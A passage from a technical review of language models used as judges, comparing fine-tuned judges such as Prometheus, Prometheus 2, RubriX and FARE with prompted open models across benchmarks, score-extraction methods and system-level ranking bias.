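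On Prometheus's data, DeBERTa reached correlations of 0.835 for rubrics used in training and 0.813 for new ones, close to Prometheus's 0.864 and 0.869. It was also within about a point of JudgeLM on JudgeLM's pairs. It did much worse than Auto-J on Auto-J's pairs, scoring 31.7% against Auto-J's 53.6%, possibly because many of those pairs are longer than the 512 tokens DeBERTa can read.

The three new models' scores on Prometheus's test set had correlations of 0.954 to 0.977 with each other but only 0.623 to 0.630 with GPT-4's. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since all three had learned to predict the same target scores. The formula that linked the judge, GPT-4 and people on FLASK can remove that part. If $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between two models and $r_{aT}$ and $r_{bT}$ are their correlations with the targets, the correlation between what is left of their scores is

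$$r_{uv} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{aT}\,r_{bT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{aT}^2)(1-r_{bT}^2)}}$$

For DeBERTa and the Vicuna model that writes text, this gives $(0.954 - 0.835 \times 0.826)/0.310 = 0.85$. When the two models miss a target, they nearly always miss it in the same direction, so they must have learned the same cues from the training responses. For the same Vicuna model and GPT-4, the result is only 0.05. Apart from their link to the targets, their scores have almost nothing in common. (These figures use the correlations for training rubrics. Those for new rubrics give 0.86 and 0.06.)

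This is good evidence that models trained on the Feedback Collection learn cues other than GPT-4's judgement, but weaker evidence that they learn only those cues. DeBERTa's success shows that a model can pass this test without following instructions, but it doesn't show that Prometheus can't follow them. The cues may also exist only in responses that GPT-4 wrote to specification. On Vicuna Bench, where ordinary chatbots wrote the responses, fine-tuning more than doubled Llama-2-Chat 13B's correlation with GPT-4, so some of what it learned was useful for judging other responses.

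The study also covers only the first generation of judges, which were fine-tuned from models released in 2023 or earlier. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't inspect the results by hand, a check that would have shown how many errors came from unusable outputs. They propose keeping fine-tuned judges but sending GPT-4 the cases where a judge's confidence is lowest.

*FairJudge* is a more recent counterexample. Its judges, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched or outperformed PandaLM and JudgeLM on the benchmarks tested, and *FairJudge* presents this as a sign that training to judge can generalise. However, doing well on several benchmarks doesn't show that a judge can handle a format that wasn't in its training data.

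### Prometheus 2 and the two formats

Prometheus 2 combines a model trained on single responses with one trained on pairs, so it should handle a change of format better. The 8x7B version was still less accurate when it scored the two responses separately than when it compared them directly. Kim and colleagues ran the same test on other judges. Each cell gives the figure for separate scoring first, then the figure for direct comparison. Tied scores count as mistakes.

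| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench Human Judgment | Auto-J Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-J 13B | 46.6% / 75.6% | 48.1% / 69.1% | 47.4% / 76.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.2% / 74.7% | 63.2% / 70.8% | 68.1% / 75.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.6% / 94.6% | 62.7% / 77.7% | 61.0% / 82.9% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 83.7% / 91.0% | 68.0% / 79.9% | 54.3% / 83.1% |

A fine-tuned judge can work in more than one format. Prometheus 2 7B lost less than eight points of accuracy on any test set when it scored two responses separately instead of comparing them, whereas the first Prometheus did far worse when it had to compare them. A small gap between formats doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always guessed would have no gap. On HHH Alignment, Prometheus 2 7B was almost equally accurate in both formats, but GPT-4-1106 was more accurate even in its own worse format.

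A judge trained on both pairs and single responses can still do poorly on one of them. Auto-J was trained on both, but fell below 50% on all three sets when it scored each response separately. This may be because its training data had far fewer single responses than pairs.

Kim and colleagues concede that Prometheus 2 handles only the two formats it was trained on. It may do poorly when asked for scores from 1 to 10, a ranking of five responses or a checklist, while a large commercial model can usually follow a clear description of a new format. Prometheus 2 therefore addresses the complaint that fine-tuned judges are limited to one format, but not the broader complaint that they can't follow new instructions.

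### Telling a correct answer from an incorrect one

Agreement with people is a poor test of a judge on hard problems, because people may prefer a convincing wrong answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *JudgeBench* by using questions with known answers. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The resulting 350 pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and cover college-level knowledge, reasoning puzzles, mathematics and programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives a judge little help in picking the correct one. Length gives little help either, since correct and incorrect answers average 562 and 561 tokens.

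Tan and colleagues ran each judge on every pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. They counted the pair as wrong if the judge chose a different answer.

| Judge | Correct | Verdict changed with the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PandaLM 7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
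| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Skywork 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |

Skywork's judges are fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, a stronger base model than the other judges had. GPT-4o scored 56.6% when prompted to answer the question itself before judging.

A judge that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%, because it would have to be right twice in a row to get credit. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50% and describe most of the fine-tuned judges as worse than that. Measured against 25%, JudgeLM 7B was no better than chance, while both versions of Prometheus 2 were above it.

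Prometheus 2 scored low mostly because its verdicts were inconsistent. The 7B model changed its verdict in about half the pairs when the two responses were swapped, as often as random guessing would. When its verdict stayed the same, it was right about 73% of the time, compared with about 70% for Skywork 70B. The pairs on which a weak judge is consistent are probably easier, so these figures don't show that the two judges are equally good. Running Prometheus 2 in both orders and discarding verdicts that change would still remove many of its mistakes, but it would leave about half the pairs undecided.

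Technical problems lowered some scores further. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers. PandaLM also called a tie in 479 of 700 judgements, although no pair was tied. Prometheus 2 7B gave 73 verdicts that the researchers couldn't interpret.

Judging these answers takes much the same ability as solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions directly and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. It was better at judging than solving in mathematics, but in programming it solved 73.8% of the questions and judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. A small judge that can't solve a problem has little basis for judging the answers without a reference answer, and fine-tuning it on grades is unlikely to teach it to solve the problem.

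Newer judges do far better. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model to write out a discussion between several imagined judges before giving its verdict. On an enlarged JudgeBench of 620 response pairs, it was correct in both presentation orders for 68.0% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for a 70B Skywork judge. With each pair shown in a single order, the two judges scored 74.5% and 65.8%, where chance would be 50%.

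*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 88.3% for a judge built on a 26-billion-parameter model. Limiting the judge's output to 4,096 tokens lowered this to 83.7%, because it sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. These figures are hard to compare because they were counted differently, but a fine-tuned judge can clearly do well on JudgeBench. The early judges' low accuracy is more likely due to their weak base models than to fine-tuning.

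### Do judges read the rubric or follow the numbers?

In nearly every rubric a model has seen, a higher number is better. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Prometheus, reversed the numbers in each rubric but kept the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent response a 1. They converted the reversed scores back with $6 - s$ and checked whether they matched the scores from the normal rubric.

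Some scores would differ anyway, because models don't always repeat their own scores even with random sampling turned off. The researchers therefore also ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of identical scores in the two normal runs and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that match after reversal. A $\Delta$ of 0 means that reversing the scale did no more than running the judge again.

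They tested seven general-purpose models on five evaluation sets. These are the results for six of them on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric:

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | $\Delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.970 | 0.847 | 0.123 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.832 | 0.788 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.865 | 0.812 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.942 | 0.700 | 0.242 |
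| GPT-5 mini | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 0.850 | 0.042 |

The seventh model, Qwen3.5-122B, was more sensitive to reversal than the smaller Qwen model on four of the five sets. Across all seven models and five sets, $\Delta$ was above zero in 34 of 35 cases and above 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30. The commercial models' wide confidence intervals suggest that their figures come from much smaller samples.

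A judge's consistency with itself is weak evidence that it uses the rubric. Gemma-4-31B repeated its scores almost perfectly when rerun, but reversing the scale changed many more of them.

The effect also depended on the criterion. In SummEval, the set of news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when rating a summary's consistency with its article, and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on habits about numbers when they have a text to check against. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety was also among the more affected criteria on BiGGen Bench despite its fairly explicit rubrics.

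These models still use the rubric. After the scale was reversed, their ratings matched their original judgments 70% to 85% of the time on BiGGen Bench, so they mostly followed the new meanings and sometimes reverted to the old ones. A judge that ignored the descriptions and gave its usual numbers would have matched only where it gave a 3. People might also make mistakes with a scale where 1 is best, but the study has no human comparison.

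Averaging the normal and converted scores improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases on SummEval and BiGGen Bench. Most of the benefit may come from averaging two scores rather than reversing one. In 20 comparisons, this method never clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs.

None of the seven judges was fine-tuned for grading. Prometheus might do worse, because 5 was the best score in all 100,000 of its training examples. Reversing its rubrics so that 1 is the best score would test the classifier claim more directly than HaluEval did, since the judge could pass by reading the score descriptions, without any extra knowledge.

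## Is a fine-tuned judge still better than a prompted open model?

Fine-tuning still makes a judge model better at the kinds of grading that its training data covers. On other kinds, a newer open model with no training as a judge often does as well or better. The case for fine-tuning looked stronger in 2024, when Prometheus 2 7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, reached a correlation of 0.545 with human ratings on FLASK, up from under 0.38 for Mistral 7B itself. But Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and general-purpose models of about the same size have since become much better judges.

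### Judges with no special training

In June 2026, *SLMJury* tested 16 general-purpose models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models scored the 1,600 SummEval news summaries, which have human scores, and 80 MT-Bench conversations, which have reference scores from two much larger models. The table gives Spearman correlations with these existing scores for seven of the 16 models.

| Judge | SummEval, with people | MT-Bench, with larger models |
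| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.324 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.219 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.487 | 0.550 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | 0.479 | 0.570 |

On SummEval, Qwen3 8B scores 0.13 higher than its predecessor, Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.16 higher than Llama 3.1 8B. A judge fine-tuned from one of the older models would have to gain that much to match Qwen3 8B.

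The MT-Bench figures are rough because they come from only 80 conversations. The 95% intervals are about 0.40 to 0.70 for Phi-4-Reasoning and −0.01 to 0.42 for Phi-4, though the gap between the two is still probably real. Both come from the same base model, but Phi-4-Reasoning was also trained to work through problems at length before it answers. That training had nothing to do with grading, and it didn't help on SummEval, but it may have helped more on MT-Bench than most grading-specific training does.

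Results for untrained judges are less encouraging in Tiwari's September study. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen for 92.3%, but their Pearson correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. Since the models' scores hardly vary between runs, averaging more runs wouldn't bring them closer to the human scores.

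Combining the two judges wouldn't help much either. Their scores correlate more strongly with each other (0.531) than with human scores. The correlation is still 0.48 after controlling for the human scores, so the judges make many of the same errors. If both sets of scores had the same spread, their average would have a correlation of about 0.35 with human scores, barely higher than Qwen's alone.

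Correlations also varied by subject. Qwen's was 0.678 on factual questions but 0.132 on writing, and LLaMA's was 0.592 on factual questions but 0.026 on mathematics. Each category has only 60 responses, all from the very weak GPT-2, and both judges were old by 2026, so the low correlations may not apply to newer models grading ordinary chatbots.

### Trained judges and their base models

Neither of those studies includes a fine-tuned judge. Measuring what fine-tuning adds requires comparing a judge with its base model, or at least with a similar model that wasn't trained to judge, on the same test. Three teams published such comparisons in 2025, each testing its own judges.

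*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a judge that the company Atla built from Llama 3.1 8B, using 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. For each example, a language model wrote one critique arguing for the correct verdict and another arguing for a wrong one. Training made the judge more likely to produce the first and less likely to produce the second. On a five-point scale, the wrong score was always at least two points off, so the judge learned mainly from large mistakes.

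*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Prometheus 2 data and on new data generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new data consisted of graded answers in five languages other than English and 80,000 graded translations.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained the FARE judges at Salesforce on 2.5 million examples (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, 2025). The model judged each example four times. If any verdict was correct, they trained the model on one of the correct attempts, and otherwise they discarded the example. The model therefore learns from its own reasoning without copying a larger model's style.

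| Trained judge | Test | Untrained model | Trained judge's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selene Mini 8B | FLASK (Pearson) | 0.448 | 0.613 |
| Selene Mini 8B | BiGGen Bench (Pearson) | 0.452 | 0.584 |
| Selene Mini 8B | Medical dialogues, expert labels | 64% | 74% |
| Selene Mini 8B | Financial answers, expert labels | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | Literary translation, human ratings (Kendall) | 0.177 | 0.435 |
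| M-Prometheus 7B | RewardBench, English pairs | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | Literary translation, human ratings (Kendall) | 0.311 | 0.479 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | RewardBench, English pairs | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| FARE 8B | JudgeBench | 52.3% | 55.7% |
| FARE 8B | When2Call, use of software tools | 64.8% | 80.3% |
| FARE 20B | JudgeBench | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| FARE 20B | When2Call, use of software tools | 61.3% | 76.7% |

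The untrained models in the FARE rows are Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20B.

Most of the large gains are on tasks that the training data covered. M-Prometheus was trained on graded translations, and FARE was trained on correct software commands with errors deliberately inserted. On two sets not in the table, PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, FARE 8B scored about a point lower than Qwen3 8B. Selene Mini is the best evidence that fine-tuning also helps on tasks outside the training data. It beat its base model on 10 of 11 benchmarks and on both sets with expert labels, which Atla says lie outside the model's training domains.

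Pombal and colleagues also trained newer base models on the original Prometheus 2 data, though they used both formats together instead of merging two models.

| 7B model | RewardBench | Literary translation (Kendall) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, trained on the Prometheus 2 data | 70.8% | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 78.2% | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the Prometheus 2 data | 77.7% | 0.284 |
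| Qwen2.5, trained on that data and graded translations | 77.8% | 0.422 |

Without judge training, Qwen2.5 beats the trained Mistral on both tests. The data used to train Mistral made Prometheus 2 a better judge than its base model in 2024. Training Qwen2.5, released later that year, on the same data improves its ratings of translations but not its choices between two English answers.

The benefit of fine-tuning also shrinks as the base model gets larger. On RewardBench, M-Prometheus is 0.9 percentage points better than its base model at 3B, 1.4 points worse at 7B and 2.7 points worse at 14B.

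Training may help more when the judge scores answers one at a time. In another test by Pombal and colleagues, the judge scored 30 answers to the same question separately and kept the best. The chosen answer beat the original one 55.9% of the time with untrained Qwen2.5 7B as the judge and 66.4% of the time with M-Prometheus 7B. Prometheus 2 7B reached 62.6%, although it is much worse than untrained Qwen2.5 at comparing pairs. Fewer tied top scores could explain this, since the researchers picked at random among ties. A larger Llama model decided which answer was better, so people might not see the same improvement.

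A trained judge can also fall behind newer untrained models. When Xu and colleagues tested Selene 8B nine months after its release, it got 21.1% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders, below the 25% expected from guessing. Untrained Qwen3 8B got 52.3% and also beat Selene on the other four test sets. Selene's older base model, Llama 3.1, can't be the only reason for its low score, because the 8B Skywork judge was fine-tuned from the same model and reached 53.4% on JudgeBench. J1-8B, a judge trained by reinforcement learning, reached 42.0%.

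### RubriX and familiar rubrics

In October 2026, Paramasivam and Rajkumar compared their trained judge, RubriX, with the model it came from, Qwen3 8B. RubriX converts the response and each level of the rubric into lists of numbers, measures how similar the response is to each level, and turns the similarities into a probability for each level, without writing any text. Its 34,261 training examples cover 2,284 criteria, and about two thirds come from the Feedback Collection, the training data of the first Prometheus.

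On rubrics held out of training, RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time, and Qwen3 8B without fine-tuning did so 49.8% of the time. As with Prometheus on Feedback Bench, though, part of the lead probably comes from recognising how GPT-4 writes a response meant to score 2 or 4, because 74% of these test items also come from the Feedback Collection.

The lead is much smaller on responses that people rated. The table gives Spearman correlations within each prompt, except for QAGS, where the correlation is over all summaries because each article has only one.

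| Evaluation set | What people rated | RubriX | Qwen3 8B, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.483 | 0.428 |
| QAGS | Whether the article supports the summary | 0.620 | 0.616 |
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 0.320 | 0.273 |
| BiGGen Bench | Chatbot answers, one rubric per question | 0.434 | 0.527 |
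| JudgmentBench | Legal answers | 0.045 | 0.002 |

RubriX is slightly ahead on most sets, though neither judge can usefully rank the legal answers. On BiGGen Bench, RubriX is behind in all nine categories, with the largest gap in safety (0.362 to 0.545). This is surprising because BiGGen's rubrics look much like those in the Feedback Collection. The responses are a more likely cause than the rubrics, since ordinary chatbots wrote them without aiming for a particular score.

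RubriX's design may also be to blame. It never reads the response alongside the description of a level, which makes it hard to check a specific fact that the rubric mentions. The comparison with Qwen3 8B mixes the effect of training with the effect of a different architecture. RubriX can store the numbers for a rubric and reuse them, which saves time when the rubric is long. With five levels of 3,000 tokens each, it takes 28 milliseconds per response, compared with 516 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B takes only 32 milliseconds when each level is 10 tokens long.

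Paramasivam and Rajkumar recommend RubriX to users who can fine-tune it on rubrics like their own, and a general-purpose judge for unfamiliar ones.

### Generated and probability-weighted scores

Differences between judges can also come from how researchers extract the score. Prometheus writes its score as text. Paramasivam and Rajkumar instead used a probability-weighted score, $\hat{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the probability the model assigns to the score $k$ just before it writes one.

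Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 for each of two essays. It assigns the first essay a 30% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 3, and reverses those two probabilities for the second. If it outputs the most likely score, both essays get a 4. Averaging the scores weighted by probability breaks the tie, giving the first essay 4.2 and the second 3.8.

*TrustJudge* (2025) also argues, in general terms, that the most likely score discards information that the weighted score keeps. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely score produced more ties than any other method tested, and that the weighted score did better for single responses, pairs and longer lists.

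Breaking ties improves a rank correlation only if the new order tends to be right. For Pearson correlations there is a more general reason to prefer the weighted score, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, prove. Let $y$ be the reference score and $\mu$ the average reference score one should expect given everything the judge has read. The part of $y$ that $\mu$ doesn't capture is unrelated to anything the judge could output, so for any judge score $\hat{s}$,

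$$r(\hat{s}, y) = r(\hat{s}, \mu)\,\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_y}$$

The fraction doesn't depend on how the judge reports its score, so the correlation is highest when $\hat{s}$ equals $\mu$ or rises linearly with it. The weighted score equals $\mu$ if the model's probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, it may not correlate better than the written score. The proof doesn't cover Spearman or Kendall correlations.

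The weighted score has less of an advantage when the model writes a comment first. After writing "clear overall, but two terms need explaining", a model may put almost all the probability on a 4, so the weighted score is also close to 4. The study of judgment distributions found that reasoning concentrated the probabilities in this way, and results were often better without the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues still found that the weighted score gave higher correlations after written reasoning, so the method is worth trying with a judge like Prometheus but may not change much.

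*REAL* also uses the weighted score in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning for judges rewards only an exact match, so, like Prometheus's training, it treats every wrong score alike. *REAL* instead gives the reward

$$-(\hat{s} - y)^2 + \lambda \log p(y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which rewards putting a high probability on the correct score. If the reference is a 5, then without that term a weighted score of 4 would cost 1 point and a weighted score of 1 would cost 16. Training makes comments that lead to accurate scores more likely, and it also adjusts the score probabilities directly.

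In the developers' own tests, this raised the average Pearson correlation of Qwen3-32B by 0.183 and the Spearman correlation by 0.112. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning that also used the weighted score were 0.084 and 0.072. Reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward, starting from the same fine-tuned model, lowered the correlations. A strong base model can therefore still benefit from training, but the reward has to reflect how far off a score is.

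### Reading a verdict from inside the model

A model may register that a response fails a criterion and still write "yes". To test for this, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) used a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at the last token of the prompt, before it produces any output. If $h$ is this list, the probe's estimate of the probability that the response meets the criterion is

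$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself stays as it is.

The researchers compared the probe with the model's written yes or no and with its probabilities for those two words. They tested each method on Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's verdicts. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o on 300 science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and is 1 for a perfect judge.

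| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.708 | 0.520 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.642 | 0.754 | 0.861 |

Fine-tuning greatly improves the 1.7B model's written verdicts but does not improve the probe. It seems to have taught the model to express a judgement it could already make. The 8B model had less room for this kind of improvement, and on the study's other dataset, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of its written verdicts from 88.8% to 84.6%.

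The probe did need training, however. It learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 questions, and it reached 0.767 when trained on only 50. The researchers also chose the probe's cut-off between yes and no using separate data, but fixed the cut-off for the yes/no probabilities at even odds. If Qwen3 1.7B favours one answer, a better cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

In the research team's check on the other dataset, people agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were over more subjective criteria such as clarity.

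The researchers then used the judges to train another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. GPT-4o graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Final score |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, probe | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 4B, probe | 0.588 |
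| Qwen3 8B, probe | 0.506 |
| Qwen3 8B, written verdict | 0.594 |

The smallest of these judges gave the best result and needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model's written verdicts. The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o more often but was a worse source of rewards. Its scores were often close to the maximum, which leaves little difference between answers in a group. These near-ties can be just as unhelpful as exact ties, which a probe rarely produces.

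GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, so a model that had only learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly would look successful. Two other checks suggest that the improvement is real. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases. The trained model also scored 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, up from 33.5% before training. Neither check compares the probe with the 8B judge's written verdicts, so the claim that the probe gives better rewards still depends on GPT-4o's scores.

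### Training a small judge or running a larger one

Someone with enough hardware can also use a bigger open model without fine-tuning it. Prompted gpt-oss-120B beat FARE 20B on four of Xu and colleagues' five pairwise ranking sets, scoring 70.3% on JudgeBench to FARE 20B's 64.3%. FARE 20B won only on the set covering the use of software tools. Training a small judge makes the most sense when the larger model is too slow or needs too much memory, or when the task is narrow and there are graded examples of it.

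Test conditions differ too much between papers for their scores to show reliably whether training helps. *Atla Selene Mini* lists a correlation of 0.470 for Prometheus 2 7B on FLASK, while Kim and colleagues report 0.545 with human ratings and 0.617 with GPT-4's. That spread is nearly as large as the gain Atla reports from training. Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem, but they usually come from the judge's developers, who have more reason to refine the prompt for their own model than for the untrained one.

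None of the four 2026 studies of small judges settles whether fine-tuned judges are still better than prompted open models. *SLMJury* and Tiwari tested only untrained models. The other two studies tested their authors' own trained judges, and one of them used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. An independent test comparing current trained judges with their base models, using the same prompts, the same score extraction and fresh human ratings, would be much stronger evidence. On the results so far, training is worthwhile for a small or weak base model and for a task that closely matches the training data. For grading ordinary chatbot answers on varied rubrics, a recent open model is at least as good a starting point, and Prometheus 2 is no longer the obvious choice.

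## Can its scores be used to rank models?

Most people who grade responses want to know which of several models is better, not how good one response is. They average each model's scores and compare the averages. A system-level correlation measures how well this works by comparing the average scores that two raters give each model. The correlations for the eleven models on the Japanese school assessment were system-level, while those quoted for Prometheus compare scores for individual responses.

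If $h_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ are the human and judge scores for model $i$ on prompt $j$, and $c$ is any of the three coefficients, then

$$c_{\text{system}} = c\big(\{(\bar h_i, \bar m_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big), \qquad \bar h_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{ij}, \quad \bar m_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m_{ij}$$

for $N$ models and $M$ prompts.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The judge's score can differ from the human score in three ways:

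$$m_{ij} = h_{ij} + a + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $a$ is an offset that applies to every model, so it can't change the ranking, $b_i$ is extra credit that the judge gives to model $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is a random error. Averaging over $M$ responses divides the standard deviation of the random error by $\sqrt{M}$. A standard deviation of one point per response shrinks to 0.1 over 100 responses and 0.03 over 1,000. The bias $b_i$ stays the same however many responses the judge scores.

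A judge that is mediocre on single responses can therefore rank models very well if it has no such bias. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for the models' true averages, 1 for the true scores within each model, and 1 for the judge's errors. The pooled correlation is then 0.72, but the system-level correlation is 0.99 with 1,000 responses per model.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, found a similar contrast with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. On one question-answering system's responses, ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was only 0.31, but its average scores for whole systems tracked average human ratings well. They warn against relying on this system-level agreement, because developers can raise a system's ROUGE scores without improving its answers. In an earlier summarisation contest, systems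 reached the ROUGE scores of human-written summaries while human ratings of the systems hardly improved.

If two models have true averages of 3.6 and 3.5, and a judge adds 0.2 to every score of the second, the judge's averages are 3.6 and 3.7, and it ranks the worse model first. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each model and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled correlation between judge and human scores is still 0.89. Removing the bias would raise it only to 0.895, so nobody could detect the bias from the correlation.

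Because this judge is biased, scoring more responses makes it less likely to pick the better model. It picks the better model 26% of the time with 100 responses from each model, and 2% of the time with 1,000. An equally noisy judge without the bias would pick it 74% of the time with 100 responses and 98% of the time with 1,000.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment on the related problem of finding the best few candidates with a limited number of comparisons. With a Llama judge and 120 comparisons, choosing pairs more cleverly raised the share of top candidates found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Modelling the judge's bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

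### Five judges and nine models

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much a ranking depends on the judge. They had five commercial models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, showing each pair in both orders. Each pair had one user's vote, and the answers came from nine chatbots. The median Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.67, although they had registered a prediction before collecting the main results that it would exceed 0.8.

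The table also compares the judges' results with the human votes on pairs of chatbots. The human votes had a statistically significant winner on 23 pairs. The fourth column shows how many of those pairs also had a significant result from the judge, and how many of these results had the same winner. The last column counts the pairs where up to 100 verdicts didn't reliably reproduce the human result, out of the 23 pairs with a human win rate at least ten points from 50%.

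| Judge | Kappa, single votes | Kendall, ranking | Right winner | Not reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite agree only weakly with single votes, but they put only 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order because their errors mostly average out. They needed at most 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Luna puts 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, and collecting more verdicts doesn't improve its ranking.

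Researchers without human ratings often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. In this study, the check helped only when one judge was poor. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku removed most of Luna's mistakes, but only 8 pairs still had a conclusion. Someone who had only the judges' verdicts couldn't tell whether the check was helping.

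The judges are compared here with the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users, so Haiku's lead over the larger Claude models doesn't show that its verdicts are more correct. With only nine chatbots, the rank correlations alone also can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Han and Kim got better evidence by comparing each judge's support for a company's chatbots with the voters' support. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' chatbots, Haiku was biased against its own company's, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

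### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge can score its own company's models higher because they are better, so a test for favouritism has to control for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) does this statistically and finds that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher than their quality justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Many of the effects were small, but the models being ranked had similar scores, so even small effects could change their order.

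*Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares how judges from different families rate the same model. In every family tested, judges favored models from their own family more than other judges did. One reason may be familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to responses from their own family as to responses from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

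For Prometheus, the more relevant question is whether a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Auto-J's) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of the smaller Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these trained copies, or students, against each other.

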